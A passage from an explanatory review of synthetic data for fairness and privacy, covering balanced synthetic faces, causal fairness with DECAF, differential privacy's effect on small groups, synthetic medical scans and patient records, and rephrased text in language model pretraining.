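Karpukhin and colleagues report that balancing works. They compared a network trained on 500,000 of their balanced images with networks trained on two other synthetic datasets, from Vec2Face and HyperFace. On BFW, the disparity in accuracy was 0.043, compared with 0.087 for Vec2Face and 0.068 for HyperFace. They also calculated a skewed error ratio for each group *g*:

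SER_g = (share of same-person pairs missed in group *g*) / (share missed overall).

A ratio of 1 means a group has the average share of misses. Averaged over the five standard tests, the ratio for the worst-served racial group was 1.10 with SynthFaces, 1.28 with HyperFace and 1.53 with Vec2Face.

The SynthFaces network was much less accurate, though, averaging 76.4% on the standard tests compared with 93.5% for the Vec2Face network. Low accuracy leaves less room for gaps between groups, and a system that rejected every pair would get a perfect ratio of 1 for every group. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the balanced composition of the data and an earlier stage of training. The SynthFaces network also had a larger architecture than the others, and they did not train the same architecture on real photographs for comparison. The experiment suggests that balancing can make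 errors more equal, but it doesn't show that any group would get better results.

### What could explain the disagreement

None of these studies changed one factor at a time, so the causes remain uncertain. The results clearly depend on the benchmark, since data from Vec2Face gave the worst results for African faces on RFW but for Asian faces on BFW and BA-test. They also depend on the measure. With a single threshold for everyone, a network that gives high similarity scores to all pairs of faces in a group will miss few genuine matches in that group but produce many false ones. The BFW and BA-test results do not count these false matches.

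The generator's training data are another likely cause. When Karpukhin and colleagues requested equal numbers of every combination of labels, the combinations that were rare in the 50,000 real embeddings came out with many near-identical faces. Removing the near-copies and other faulty images cut about 28,000 identities to 15,000 and made the ages noticeably less balanced. The designers had to choose between equal numbers and variety because the generator had been trained on too few real people in those groups to provide both. Marwala's condition that the source for synthetic African faces must already include every kind of person describes the same problem.

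Balanced prompts don't solve the problem either. The same researchers generated 1,000 faces with Flux.2, a text-to-image model, using one generic prompt, and another 1,000 using prompts that cycled through demographic descriptions. The second set had much closer to equal numbers of each demographic group, but its faces were less varied. The average distance between each face and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.257 in the first set to 0.201 in the second.

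The face encoder, the network that produces the embeddings, may add its own bias. The method uses it to check whether two invented people are different enough and whether two pictures show the same person. If the encoder was trained on few Asian women, it may separate their faces poorly, and the synthetic dataset will reflect those errors. Nobody has shown that this caused VFace10K's weak results for Asian women, but the encoder does affect synthetic datasets in another way. Because the method requires invented people to have dissimilar embeddings, the datasets contain no close relatives. In a test on identical twins, only one of 11 synthetic datasets gave a result above the 50% expected from guessing, at 50.15%. The real datasets CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M reached 54.17% and 64.20%.

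Higher average accuracy does not guarantee smaller gaps between demographic groups. Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, shrank real training photographs and enlarged them again to imitate distant surveillance images. Training on the mildest version raised a compact network's score on real low-resolution faces from 52.6 to 54.7, but such gains in average accuracy did not reduce demographic bias on RFW.

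Balanced synthetic faces may be more useful for correcting a network already trained on real faces than as the only training data. Vidal and colleagues cite a study by Pietro Melzi and colleagues that used synthetic faces from GANDiffFace to reduce the gender and demographic bias of networks trained on CASIA-WebFace. Training on GANDiffFace alone produced one of the largest gaps on RFW, 10.8 points.

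### Blond men and worst-group accuracy

Bias can also arise when the feature a model should recognise is correlated with something else in the picture. In CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, most people with blond hair are women. A network can therefore score well by using signs of gender to predict hair colour, but it will often be wrong about blond men. The usual measure of this failure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and trait where the network performs worst. Ordinary training on CelebA gives an average accuracy of 94.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 47.8%.

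Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, tried to break such links with balanced synthetic images. They sorted the real images into four groups, such as blond men and non-blond women, and divided each group into clusters of similar pictures. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Stable Diffusion on each cluster with DreamBooth. The copies generated 5,000 images per group, and the researchers kept the 75% that best fitted the label and the group. They trained a classifier on these images, then trained only its final layer on the real data, so that it could adapt to real photographs without relearning the bias.

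They tested the method on hair colour, on birds whose backgrounds usually match their habitat, and on gender in faces where most females were adults and most males were children. They also made an extreme version of each dataset where 99.9% of the images followed the misleading pattern. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary training | Unmodified Stable Diffusion | Clustered DreamBooth | Group-DRO |
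|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 74.6% | 88.1% | 91.4% |
| Birds, extreme | 29.0% | 69.9% | 84.2% | 23.5% |
| Hair colour | 47.8% | 76.4% | 84.1% | 88.9% |
| Hair colour, extreme | 31.7% | 77.1% | 81.8% | 27.2% |
| Gender | 74.3% | 62.0% | 76.0% | 81.6% |
| Gender, extreme | 31.0% | 67.8% | 60.5% | 30.5% |

Group-DRO, an existing technique that generates no data, concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest error. It did better than synthetic images on all three original datasets. Synthetic images were far more useful in the extreme versions, where the real data contained almost no blond men. The researchers generated images of blond men using copies of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on blond women. This could work because Stable Diffusion had already learned from web images what blond men look like. The benefit came from an outside source, as in the successful cases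 of augmentation that Kulynych and colleagues describe.

The method failed when the generator didn't produce the images requested. When prompted for a waterbird on land, unmodified Stable Diffusion included water in more than half of the images. In the extreme version of the gender task, some images meant to show girls showed boys, and others were greyscale or looked nothing like the dataset. In that case, fine-tuning the generator gave worse results than using it unmodified.

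As results for blond men improved, average accuracy on the original hair-colour dataset fell from 94.9% to 88.4%. Results also depended on how the developers combined the data. Mixing real and synthetic images in a single round of training gave a worst-group accuracy of only 48.3% on this task.

Someone must first identify the misleading link and label every training image accordingly. The method then treats the whole link as an error. That is reasonable for hair colour, which a network should judge from the hair. It would be less reasonable for a disease that really is more common in one sex. Medical scans balanced by group raise the same difficulty.

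### Which correlations are unfair

In tables of records, the unfair link may run through several columns. Suppose a lender approves loans at these rates:

| | Works full time | Approved if full time | Approved if part time | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 80% | 40% | 64% |
| Women | 30% | 70% | 30% | 42% |

Women are less likely to get a loan partly because the lender treats them worse than men who work the same hours, and partly because fewer women than men work full time. Whether the second reason is unfair is a moral and legal question that cannot be settled from the records.

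DECAF, a generator that Boris van Breugel, Mihaela van der Schaar and colleagues introduced in 2021, requires its user to answer that question. The user first draws a causal graph, with arrows from each column to the columns it affects. In this example, the arrows run from gender to hours, from gender to approval and from hours to approval. DECAF then trains a GAN on the real, biased records to produce gender, then hours, then approval, each from its direct causes. When generating new records, the user removes the arrows that carry unfair influence, for instance by giving the approval step a gender unrelated to the applicant's own.

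DECAF offers three definitions of fairness, each of which removes different arrows from the causal graph. "Fairness through unawareness" removes only the direct arrow from gender to approval. Suppose men and women each make up half the applicants, and the lender replaces their separate approval rates with the average for each type of working hours. It then approves 75% of full-time and 35% of part-time workers. This gives approval rates of 59% for men and 47% for women, which shrinks the gap from 22 points to 12. "Demographic parity" removes every route from gender to approval, and both rates become 53%. "Conditional fairness" keeps the routes that the user considers legitimate, so the 12-point gap stays if working hours count as legitimate.

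Where the user cuts an indirect route also matters. Removing the arrow from gender to hours would produce a table in which equal shares of men and women work full time and get loans. But a model trained on that table would still favour full-time workers, so real women would still get loans less often than men (47% against 59%). To prevent this, the user has to cut the arrow from hours to approval, so that the model learns to ignore hours. This is an example of van Breugel and van der Schaar's warning that a model trained on a dataset that looks fair can still make unfair predictions.

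Ignoring hours makes the model less accurate at predicting the lender's past decisions. Some of that loss is intended, since those decisions were biased, but hours may also contain useful information about who can repay. In a later comparison on educational records, *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (2025), Qinyi Liu and colleagues found that DECAF gave the best balance of privacy and fairness among the generators they tested but reduced predictive accuracy. DECAF also depends on a correct graph with no important cause missing. Several graphs can fit the same records equally well, and each may imply different cuts.

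### Why privacy works against small groups

Developers often want synthetic records to be private as well as fair. The standard guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. For any two source datasets *S* and *S′* that differ by one person, and any set of possible outputs *E*, a generator *G* must satisfy

P(*G*(*S*) ∈ *E*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*G*(*S′*) ∈ *E*).

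A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person can make any output at most about 10.5% more likely.

The same rule also hides small groups. Removing *k* people can change the probability by a factor of at most *e*^(*k*ε), or about 1.35 for three people and an ε of 0.1. The synthetic data must therefore look nearly the same whether or not the original data includes a group of three.

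Generators usually achieve this by adding random noise. One person changes a count by at most one, so a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1, whatever the size of the group. This is an error of 0.14% for a group of 10,000 people but about 70% for a group of 20, whose noisy count could be negative.

Georgi Ganev, Bristena Oprisanu and Emiliano De Cristofaro tested three differentially private generators in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2022). Some made small groups larger relative to big ones, and others made them smaller. In both cases, classifiers trained on the synthetic records lost more accuracy on the under-represented groups. Increasing a group's size did not recover the information about its members that the noise added for privacy had hidden.

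Accurate statistics can reveal individuals even if no real record appears, so a designer can't count on avoiding noise by releasing only invented people. Suppose a synthetic dataset accurately preserves how many people in each pair of patients have a disease: one of Ann and Ben, both Ben and Cara, and one of Ann and Cara. Then Ben and Cara have the disease and Ann doesn't. Kulynych and colleagues describe the general result, which goes back to Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim's work in 2003. If the number of simple questions is roughly proportional to the number of people in a dataset, accurate enough answers can reveal a secret yes-or-no fact about most of those people. Any dataset, synthetic or real, therefore fails to stay private if it gives accurate answers to too many questions.

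Representing small groups well requires accuracy across many combinations of traits. Ten yes-or-no traits define 20 groups when taken one at a time, 180 in pairs and 960 in threes. The groups defined by the most traits contain the fewest people, so accuracy for all of them is the hardest to guarantee while protecting privacy.

Kulynych and colleagues consider the 2020 US census a good model for handling this conflict. Attacks on the published 2010 results had shown that outsiders could reconstruct people's answers and identify who gave them. The Census Bureau therefore chose a set of important statistics, such as the population counts used to draw electoral districts, and released differentially private synthetic records that preserve them. Users can rely on the records for those purposes but not necessarily for others. Critics have objected that the method has unequal effects when officials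 use the counts for apportionment. The Bureau could decide which errors to limit, but it could not make the data accurate for every small group without weakening the privacy of the group's members.

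## Synthetic scans and patient records in medicine

Missing one melanoma can do more harm than mislabelling many harmless moles, but training sets contain far more of the moles. Hospitals use different scanners, prepare tissue differently and treat different populations, so a model that works in one may fail in another. Pooling their data would help, but privacy law often prevents it. *The Role of Synthetic Data and Generative AI in Breast Imaging* (Pesapane, D'Amelio and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortage of scans from young women, who don't usually have routine screening, and of scans that follow the same woman over time.

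Developers hope synthetic data can fill such gaps. Studies of X-rays and CT scans report gains in accuracy and fairness, especially when training ends with real images. Results for skin lesions are much less consistent. Synthetic patient records reproduce common conditions better than rare ones.

### Tissue, X-rays and skin

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) tested synthetic images on three medical tasks. For each task, they trained a diffusion model to produce images for a given diagnosis and, in two tasks, a given hospital or demographic group. They generated equal numbers of images for each hospital or group, but kept each disease as common as in the real data. They then trained a classifier on a mixture of real and synthetic images, using validation data to choose the proportions.

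One task was to detect from small microscope images whether breast cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Hospitals stain tissue differently, which changes its colour. The training images came from three hospitals and the final test images from another. Combining synthetic images with ordinary colour augmentation, which randomly alters hue and brightness, improved accuracy at the test hospital by 48.5% relative to a classifier trained without augmentation. The improvement over colour augmentation alone was only 3.2%, so most of the benefit did not require synthetic images.

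Synthetic images helped more when two of the three training hospitals had few labelled images. With one to ten labelled images from these two hospitals, the classifier trained with synthetic images did as well as the baseline did with 1,000. The generator had also learned from 1.8 million unlabelled images from the three training hospitals. The baseline classifier could not use those images, but the synthetic images passed on some of the information in them.

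Ktena and colleagues measured performance on chest X-rays by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. They trained the generator on 201,055 images from Stanford's CheXpert collection. A classifier trained only on the generator's images offered the best balance of accuracy and fairness. On 17,723 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), its average AUROC for five conditions was 5.2% higher than the baseline's, and the gap between men and women was 44.6% smaller. The gain was 21.1% for an enlarged heart but very small for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

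The X-ray generator was not trained on NIH images and had no setting for the patient's sex, so neither outside images nor demographic balancing can explain the smaller gap. However, it was trained on some Stanford images with uncertain labels, which the baseline classifier did not use. Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, also report smaller disparities between demographic groups, although only about a tenth of their synthetic X-rays had demographic labels.

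The largest gains were for skin conditions. The labelled images came from patients in Hawaii and California, and the outside test images from Australia and Colombia. The hardest test used a training set with at most 100 images of the under-represented sex. Adding synthetic images raised the classifier's sensitivity, the share of cases it detects, for three kinds of skin cancer. The relative improvement was 27.3% on US images and 63.5% on Australian ones, where the gap between the sexes also shrank by a factor of 7.5.

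However, the skin generator had also been trained on unlabelled Australian and Colombian images, as well as American ones. The classifier was not trained on any Australian diagnoses, but its synthetic training images could reflect what Australian photographs look like. A developer who knows where a model will run may be able to get unlabelled images from there, but one who sells to hospitals around the world often can't and should expect a smaller benefit.

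Dermatologists considered about half of a sample of the synthetic skin images good enough to diagnose. Their first-choice diagnosis for those images was the intended condition 56% of the time, similar to the 54% that other dermatologists achieved on real photographs. Ktena and colleagues suspect that the synthetic images helped partly because they were typical examples. Experts had confidently identified melanoma in only five of the more than 15,000 real training images, whereas the generator could produce many clear cases. This explanation seems to conflict with the finding in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* that typical pictures make poor training data. The difference may be that a quarter of the skin classifier's training images were real and could supply the atypical cases.

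### Four ways to train on chest X-rays

Ktena and colleagues always trained on real and synthetic images together. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with two-stage training, first on synthetic images and then on real ones.

Their generator, RoentGen-v2, is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on about 68,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. Each prompt gave the patient's age, race and sex, followed by the radiologist's summary of the findings. To build a balanced dataset, the researchers combined each summary with every pairing of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. Existing classifiers then checked whether each image matched the requested sex, race and age. The researchers discarded the 9.4% of prompts whose images repeatedly failed this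 check, nearly always because the race did not match.

The final set of 565,154 images included about 156,000 for each of the White, Black and Hispanic groups but only 97,903 for Asian patients. Moroianu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the generator's training data, which included just 2,452 X-rays of Asian patients. The filter could also introduce bias by favouring images in which race is unusually easy for a classifier to detect.

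They trained classifiers in four ways and tested them on real X-rays from five collections. The table gives the AUROC.

| Test images | Real only | Synthetic only | Mixed | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (same hospital) | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

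Mixing synthetic images with real ones made no significant difference at the hospital that supplied the training data, but it helped on three of the four outside collections. This benefit levelled off at about 300,000 synthetic images, or five for each real one. Two-stage training, first on synthetic images and then on real ones, gave the highest score on every collection, though it tied with mixing on CheXpert. On average, it raised the AUROC by 6.5% relative to real images alone, compared with 2.7% for mixing. With two-stage training, fewer than 10,000 real X-rays were enough to match a classifier trained on all 66,000.

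Moroianu and colleagues also compared groups defined by sex combined with race or age. They measured the gaps between subgroups in AUROC and in underdiagnosis, which is how often a model labels a patient with a finding as "no finding".

| Test images and groups | AUROC gap, real only | AUROC gap, two-stage | Underdiagnosis gap, real only | Underdiagnosis gap, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, sex and race | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.260 | 0.210 |
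| CheXpert, sex and race | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.123 | 0.099 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex and age | 0.110 | 0.104 | 0.614 | 0.519 |
| CheXpert, sex and age | 0.114 | 0.085 | 0.434 | 0.346 |
| NIH, sex and age | 0.210 | 0.168 | 0.349 | 0.269 |
| PadChest, sex and age | 0.295 | 0.315 | 0.603 | 0.490 |

The underdiagnosis gap shrank in all six comparisons but often remained very large. On MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis rates for the best-served and worst-served combinations of sex and age still differed by 52 percentage points. The AUROC gap stayed the same in one comparison and widened on PadChest, where every group's AUROC improved but some groups gained more than others. Across all the collections, only Asian women on MIMIC-CXR had no significant gain. They belong to the racial group with the fewest real X-rays in the generator's training data.

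Classifiers trained only on synthetic images were not the most accurate, but they had the smallest underdiagnosis gaps between groups defined by sex and age, followed by those trained on the mixture. A hospital that cares most about equal error rates might therefore choose a different training method from one that wants the best result for each group.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of order. The two-stage classifier started from scratch, while the others started from a network already trained on ImageNet photographs. The generator also had more information to learn from than the classifiers. It started from Stable Diffusion, which had been trained on web images, and used the radiologists' summaries, whereas the classifiers received only disease labels that software had extracted from the reports. As in other successful cases of augmentation, outside sources may account for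 part of the gain.

### The same slices in a different order

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (July 2026) test training order more directly in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*. They trained networks to recognise COVID-19 in slices from chest CT scans. They generated 40,000 synthetic slices, 2,000 for each combination of two sexes, five age bands and two diagnoses. Some networks trained on these slices mixed with 500 real ones. Others trained first on the synthetic slices and then on 585 real ones, at a tenth of the learning rate so that the second stage adjusted the networks only gently. All the networks started from ImageNet weights.

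The researchers scored each network with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. A network can get high accuracy by always choosing the more common diagnosis, but it can't get a high coefficient that way.

| Training data | Average over ten groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| Balanced subset of the real slices | 0.728 | 0.204 |
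| 500 real slices mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.696 | 0.157 |
| All real slices mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.852 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 synthetic slices, then 585 real | 0.805 | 0.524 |

Two-stage training more than tripled the score for the worst-served group compared with training on a mixture of almost the same data. Synthetic slices outnumbered real ones by 80 to 1 in the mixture, and Ibrahim and colleagues think the real slices had too little influence to correct the generator's errors. Giving the real slices extra weight in the mixture might have recovered some of the difference, but they did not test this in any of their 22 training arrangements.

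They attribute the improvement to the training schedule rather than the data, but the composition of the synthetic data also mattered. Scores were about 0.12 lower when the first stage used synthetic slices in the same demographic proportions as the real data. Networks trained this way did worse than one trained on real slices alone, however many real slices the second stage included.

Ibrahim and colleagues also claim a hundredfold reduction in real data, because 585 real slices gave better results than 58,499. That figure leaves out the 62,829 other real slices they used to train the generator. Their description of the data split suggests that those slices were also the test set for these comparisons. If so, the synthetic slices may have contained information about the test patients, which would give networks trained on them an unfair advantage over networks trained only on real slices.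 The comparison between mixing and two-stage training is more reliable because both used the same synthetic slices, but it covers only one dataset and one generator.

### Conflicting results for skin lesions

Studies that train skin lesion classifiers on synthetic images have found everything from harm to large gains, even with nearly identical set-ups. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh, 2026) reviews many of them. Bissoto and colleagues (2018) tried eight combinations of real and synthetic images, and only one gave better results than real images alone. Mikołajczyk and colleagues (2022) found that images from one GAN were nearly as good for training as real ones, while images from a related GAN that generates lesions of a requested type made the classifier worse. Ding and colleagues (2021) got an improvement from their own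 generator but not from three others.

Some of the disagreement may depend on where the test images come from. When Bissoto and colleagues tested four GAN designs in 2021, synthetic images helped on lesion images from other sources but not on the standard test. Mixing in synthetic chest X-rays from RoentGen-v2 had a similar effect, and Ktena and colleagues' gains for skin cancer were larger on Australian images than on American ones. Synthetic images may make a classifier rely less on quirks of its training collection. Test images from the same collection share those quirks, so they would not reveal that benefit.

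Medical errors in the images are another likely cause. A separate team led by Wang (2025) found that diffusion models often drew skin diseases inaccurately, and that training on these images made diagnosis worse. After the team corrected the generator with expert feedback, accuracy improved by 9 to 14 percentage points. Nagi and colleagues (2026) asked children's dermatologists to approve or reject each synthetic image. Adding only the approved images worked better than adding all of them or none. The largest gain was for patients with dark skin, but the comparison included only seven such patients, so it is weak evidence about that group.

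Expert review is expensive, so Kumarasinghe and colleagues tested whether they could choose images using automatic quality measures instead. They generated 275,472 images of seven kinds of lesion and used each of 16 measures to select a training set. The most common measure, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the overall distribution of features in real and synthetic images. Selecting with FID produced the best training images for vascular lesions but was no better than random selection for dermatofibroma, a benign growth. There were only 92 real training images of dermatofibroma, compared with 5,364 of ordinary moles.

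Kumarasinghe and colleagues then built an algorithm that weights the measures differently for each diagnosis. It improved a score that emphasises finding every case by about 0.03 compared with random selection when used with one classifier, but did not help with another. Selection also increased the privacy risk, since every selected set was closer to the real training photographs than a random set was. An image can score well on realism because it nearly copies a patient's photograph.

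### Records of a million people with diabetes

A generator of patient records has to reproduce how diagnoses follow one another over a lifetime. Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues tested this in *High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million-Patient Diabetes Cohort* (2026), using the records of 908,673 adults with diabetes in Andalusia, Spain. They trained a generator on 80% of the patients and produced 800,000 synthetic patients in each run. About 12% of these were unusable, mostly because they had no diagnosis of diabetes.

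The researchers then trained models to predict which patients would develop chronic kidney disease. On real patients, a model trained on synthetic records reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.73 for one trained on real records. The two models also relied on similar risk factors. Adding synthetic records to the real ones did not improve predictions, probably because the real dataset was already large enough for this task. Synthetic records may still be useful to researchers who cannot access the real ones.

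The generator's relative error in a condition's frequency rose substantially for conditions that affected fewer than 5% of patients. A condition at that threshold would have about 36,000 cases in the training data, so even a very large dataset does not guarantee accuracy for rare conditions. Pairs of rare conditions sometimes had the opposite relationship from the one in the real data. The generator also produced too many women, and in runs where this excess was larger, some rare conditions, such as autism, shifted further towards men.

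Standard quality scores did not reveal all of these problems. Ortuño and colleagues generated five synthetic datasets from the same training patients. In the real data, women receive more diagnoses than men in early adulthood and old age, while men receive more from about 45 to 65. One synthetic dataset followed this pattern closely, but the one that scored best for preserving relationships between pairs of variables fluctuated implausibly from age to age. A researcher who chose by that score would have picked the dataset least suitable for studying how disease differs between men and women.

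Ortuño and colleagues think the generator favours frequent, regular patterns. They also trained it with a differentially private method, which may have added to the errors for rare conditions.

### Can a generator make one hospital's patients representative?

Bing, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations*, argue that patients at one hospital do not represent the wider population, and that adding generated patients from under-represented groups can help models work for other populations. Their generator, HealthGen, produces intensive care measurements at 15-minute intervals, including realistic gaps where nobody took a measurement. These gaps are informative because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them.

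Bing and colleagues trained the generator HealthGen on MIMIC-III, a set of intensive care records from a single Boston hospital. They then used its synthetic records to train models that predicted whether a patient would soon need each of five treatments. These models did better than models trained on the output of three other generators. However, for every treatment, their AUROC was 0.04 to 0.09 lower than that of models trained on real records.

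The researchers then added synthetic patients to the real ones until every type of insurance had the same number of patients. For one fluid treatment, the original model had scored below 0.5 on patients with government insurance, which is worse than guessing. The synthetic patients raised that score significantly without lowering the scores of other groups. But very few patients in this group had received the treatment, so a handful of cases could greatly affect the result. Bing and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not help every group. In their experiments, it helped when the model performed much worse on one group than on the others but already worked reasonably well for the rest.

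Having equal numbers of patients with each type of insurance makes the dataset representative in only one sense. The test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients, so the experiment cannot show whether rebalancing would improve the model's predictions at other hospitals. Bing and colleagues say that HealthGen cannot generate patients who differ too much from those in its training data, and that an external test would strengthen their results. The evidence supports the narrower claim that rebalancing a hospital's records can improve predictions for some of that hospital's minority groups.

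### How often researchers check

Most studies of synthetic patient records don't test their results on data from another source. Castagno, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*, reviewed 37 studies that generated tables of patient data for a clinical purpose. Mihaela van der Schaar, a prominent advocate of synthetic data, is one of the co-authors. Of the 37 studies, 34 validated their results only on data from the same source. Nine of the 37 used a formal model of privacy, six explicitly evaluated fairness, and six addressed regulators' requirements.

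Many of the source datasets were small. In one study, researchers used the records of 78 breast cancer patients to generate 4,892 synthetic ones for predicting heart damage from chemotherapy. Testing on more patients from the same source can show whether the synthetic records improve predictions for that group, but not whether the original 78 resemble patients at another hospital. Castagno and colleagues also found that none of the 500 publications they screened had retested a published synthetic dataset on outside or newly collected data.

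*Synthetic data in rheumatology* (Venerito, Morrone and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader set of 228 health care studies, including work on images and text. It looks at which studies checked fidelity (whether the synthetic data statistically resemble the real data), utility (whether they work for their intended task) and privacy (whether someone could identify a patient from them). Only a minority checked all three, and privacy received the least attention. Of the 13 studies on rheumatology, two formally assessed the risk of identifying patients. Only one of the 13 shared its code or data.

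The lack of privacy checks matters because a generator can memorise its training data, yet researchers often treat synthetic data as safe by definition. Pesapane and colleagues, for example, write that institutions can share synthetic images freely because the images do not correspond to real people. But Dar and colleagues (2025), cited by Kumarasinghe and colleagues, found that diffusion models trained on CT, MRI and X-ray images had memorised about 37% of the patient scans. In the diabetes study, roughly a fifth of the synthetic records matched a real patient's record. Nearly all the matched records belonged to people with few or no diagnoses besides diabetes, whose records look alike anyway, so the matches reveal little. A copied scan is a greater risk because it may be traceable to one person.

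## Synthetic text in the training of language models

Text is far more plentiful than medical data, but language models train on trillions of tokens, and that much new, high-quality web text is hard to find. Many developers therefore add text written by other language models. Mixing rewritten web pages with real ones can make training much more efficient, but training on synthetic text alone brings little benefit. Language models are much less reliable when they are used in place of particular groups of people. Their output can also pass on traits to models trained on it, including traits that no reader would notice in the text.

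### Writing from a prompt and rephrasing

Developers can prompt a model for new text or have it rephrase existing documents. DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) traces the recent history of both methods. Prompting came first. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li showed that small models could be trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories. Microsoft then trained its Phi models on a mix of web text and synthetic text in the style of textbooks, and Phi models with under 2 billion parameters outperformed some models up to ten times larger. Cosmopedia, an open dataset of over 39 million generated textbooks, blog posts and stories, followed in 2024.

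In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced rephrasing for training language models, which means rewriting web pages as, for example, encyclopedia-style articles or lists of questions and answers. DatologyAI calls rephrasing the dominant approach of 2025 and says the makers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5, among others, reported using it heavily or benefiting from it.

Rephrasing real pages preserves more of the variety of real text than generating text from prompts, because each page supplies its own subject, names and facts. A forum post about the gearbox of a 1970s tractor becomes a synthetic article about that gearbox, a subject the generator would rarely produce on its own. With prompted text, the generator supplies the content and tends to repeat what it assigns the highest probability. Developers can vary the prompts with long lists of topics, but the content on each topic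 still comes from the generator, including its mistakes. Rephrasing preserves variety of content better than variety of style, because the generator rewrites every page in its own words.

### Kang and colleagues' thousand models

Earlier research left it unclear how useful either kind of text was. One 2024 survey found that synthetic data improve quality but reduce diversity, while another 2024 study found that diversity predicts how well the trained model performs. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tried to resolve this by training more than 1,000 language models under the same conditions. The models had between 100 million and 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens.

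The real text was English from Common Crawl. A small open model, Mistral-7B, produced three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in clear, Wikipedia-like English, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters based on keywords from Common Crawl. Kang and colleagues scored each trained model by its loss on real English text from a range of sources. Loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. They summarised the results with a formula:

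*L*(*N*, *D*) = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*.

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other terms are constants fitted to each mixture of real and synthetic text, including *E*, the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text. A simpler version, fitted to models trained on up to 100 billion tokens, predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%.

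Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web pages alone, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. But when the data budget was large, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web pages alone. With one third textbooks, models with a billion parameters overtook those trained on web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens. With two thirds textbooks, models did worse than with web pages alone.

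To find the best share of synthetic text, the researchers trained about 400 more models on between 1 and 50 billion tokens.

| Synthetic text | Best share, small models and datasets | Best share, larger ones |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages in Wikipedia style | about 30% | about 30% |
| Web pages as questions and answers | about 50% | about 30% |
| Textbooks | often under 5% | higher, but generally below the shares for rephrased text |

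The 30% figure is rough because the shares that Kang and colleagues list for this search jump from 20% to 50%, though their main experiments also included 33%. Their web pages were unfiltered, so part of the speed-up may come from cleaning up bad pages, and a developer who had already filtered the pages would probably gain less.

The textbook results don't necessarily contradict the success of the Phi models. Phi's developers argue that textbook-style text mainly improves reasoning, whereas the test text in this study excluded code and mathematics. A model could get better at solving problems without getting better at predicting ordinary web pages.

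Text rewritten by a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was better for training than text from the 3-billion version, but text from the 70-billion version was no better than the 8-billion version's and, for Wikipedia-style text, consistently worse. The most representative training set was also not the best one, at least by the crude measure of word frequency. Common Crawl's word frequencies were the closest to those of the test text, and its vocabulary was wider than that of the synthetic text, yet adding synthetic text still improved the models.

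### Better sources and longer documents

DatologyAI reports larger gains from its own rephrased dataset, BeyondWeb. The company has a commercial interest in the result because it sells data curation on the same platform it uses for research. It compared BeyondWeb with three other synthetic datasets, each making up 40% of the training text, and with ordinary web text from the RedPajama collection. The table gives average accuracy on 14 benchmarks.

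| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 50.7% | 53.5% |
| With Cosmopedia (written from prompts) | 52.2% | 55.8% |
| With RedPajama pages rephrased as questions and answers | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| With Nemotron-Synth (rephrased from selected pages) | 54.3% | 58.8% |
| BeyondWeb (rephrased from selected pages) | 57.4% | 60.8% |

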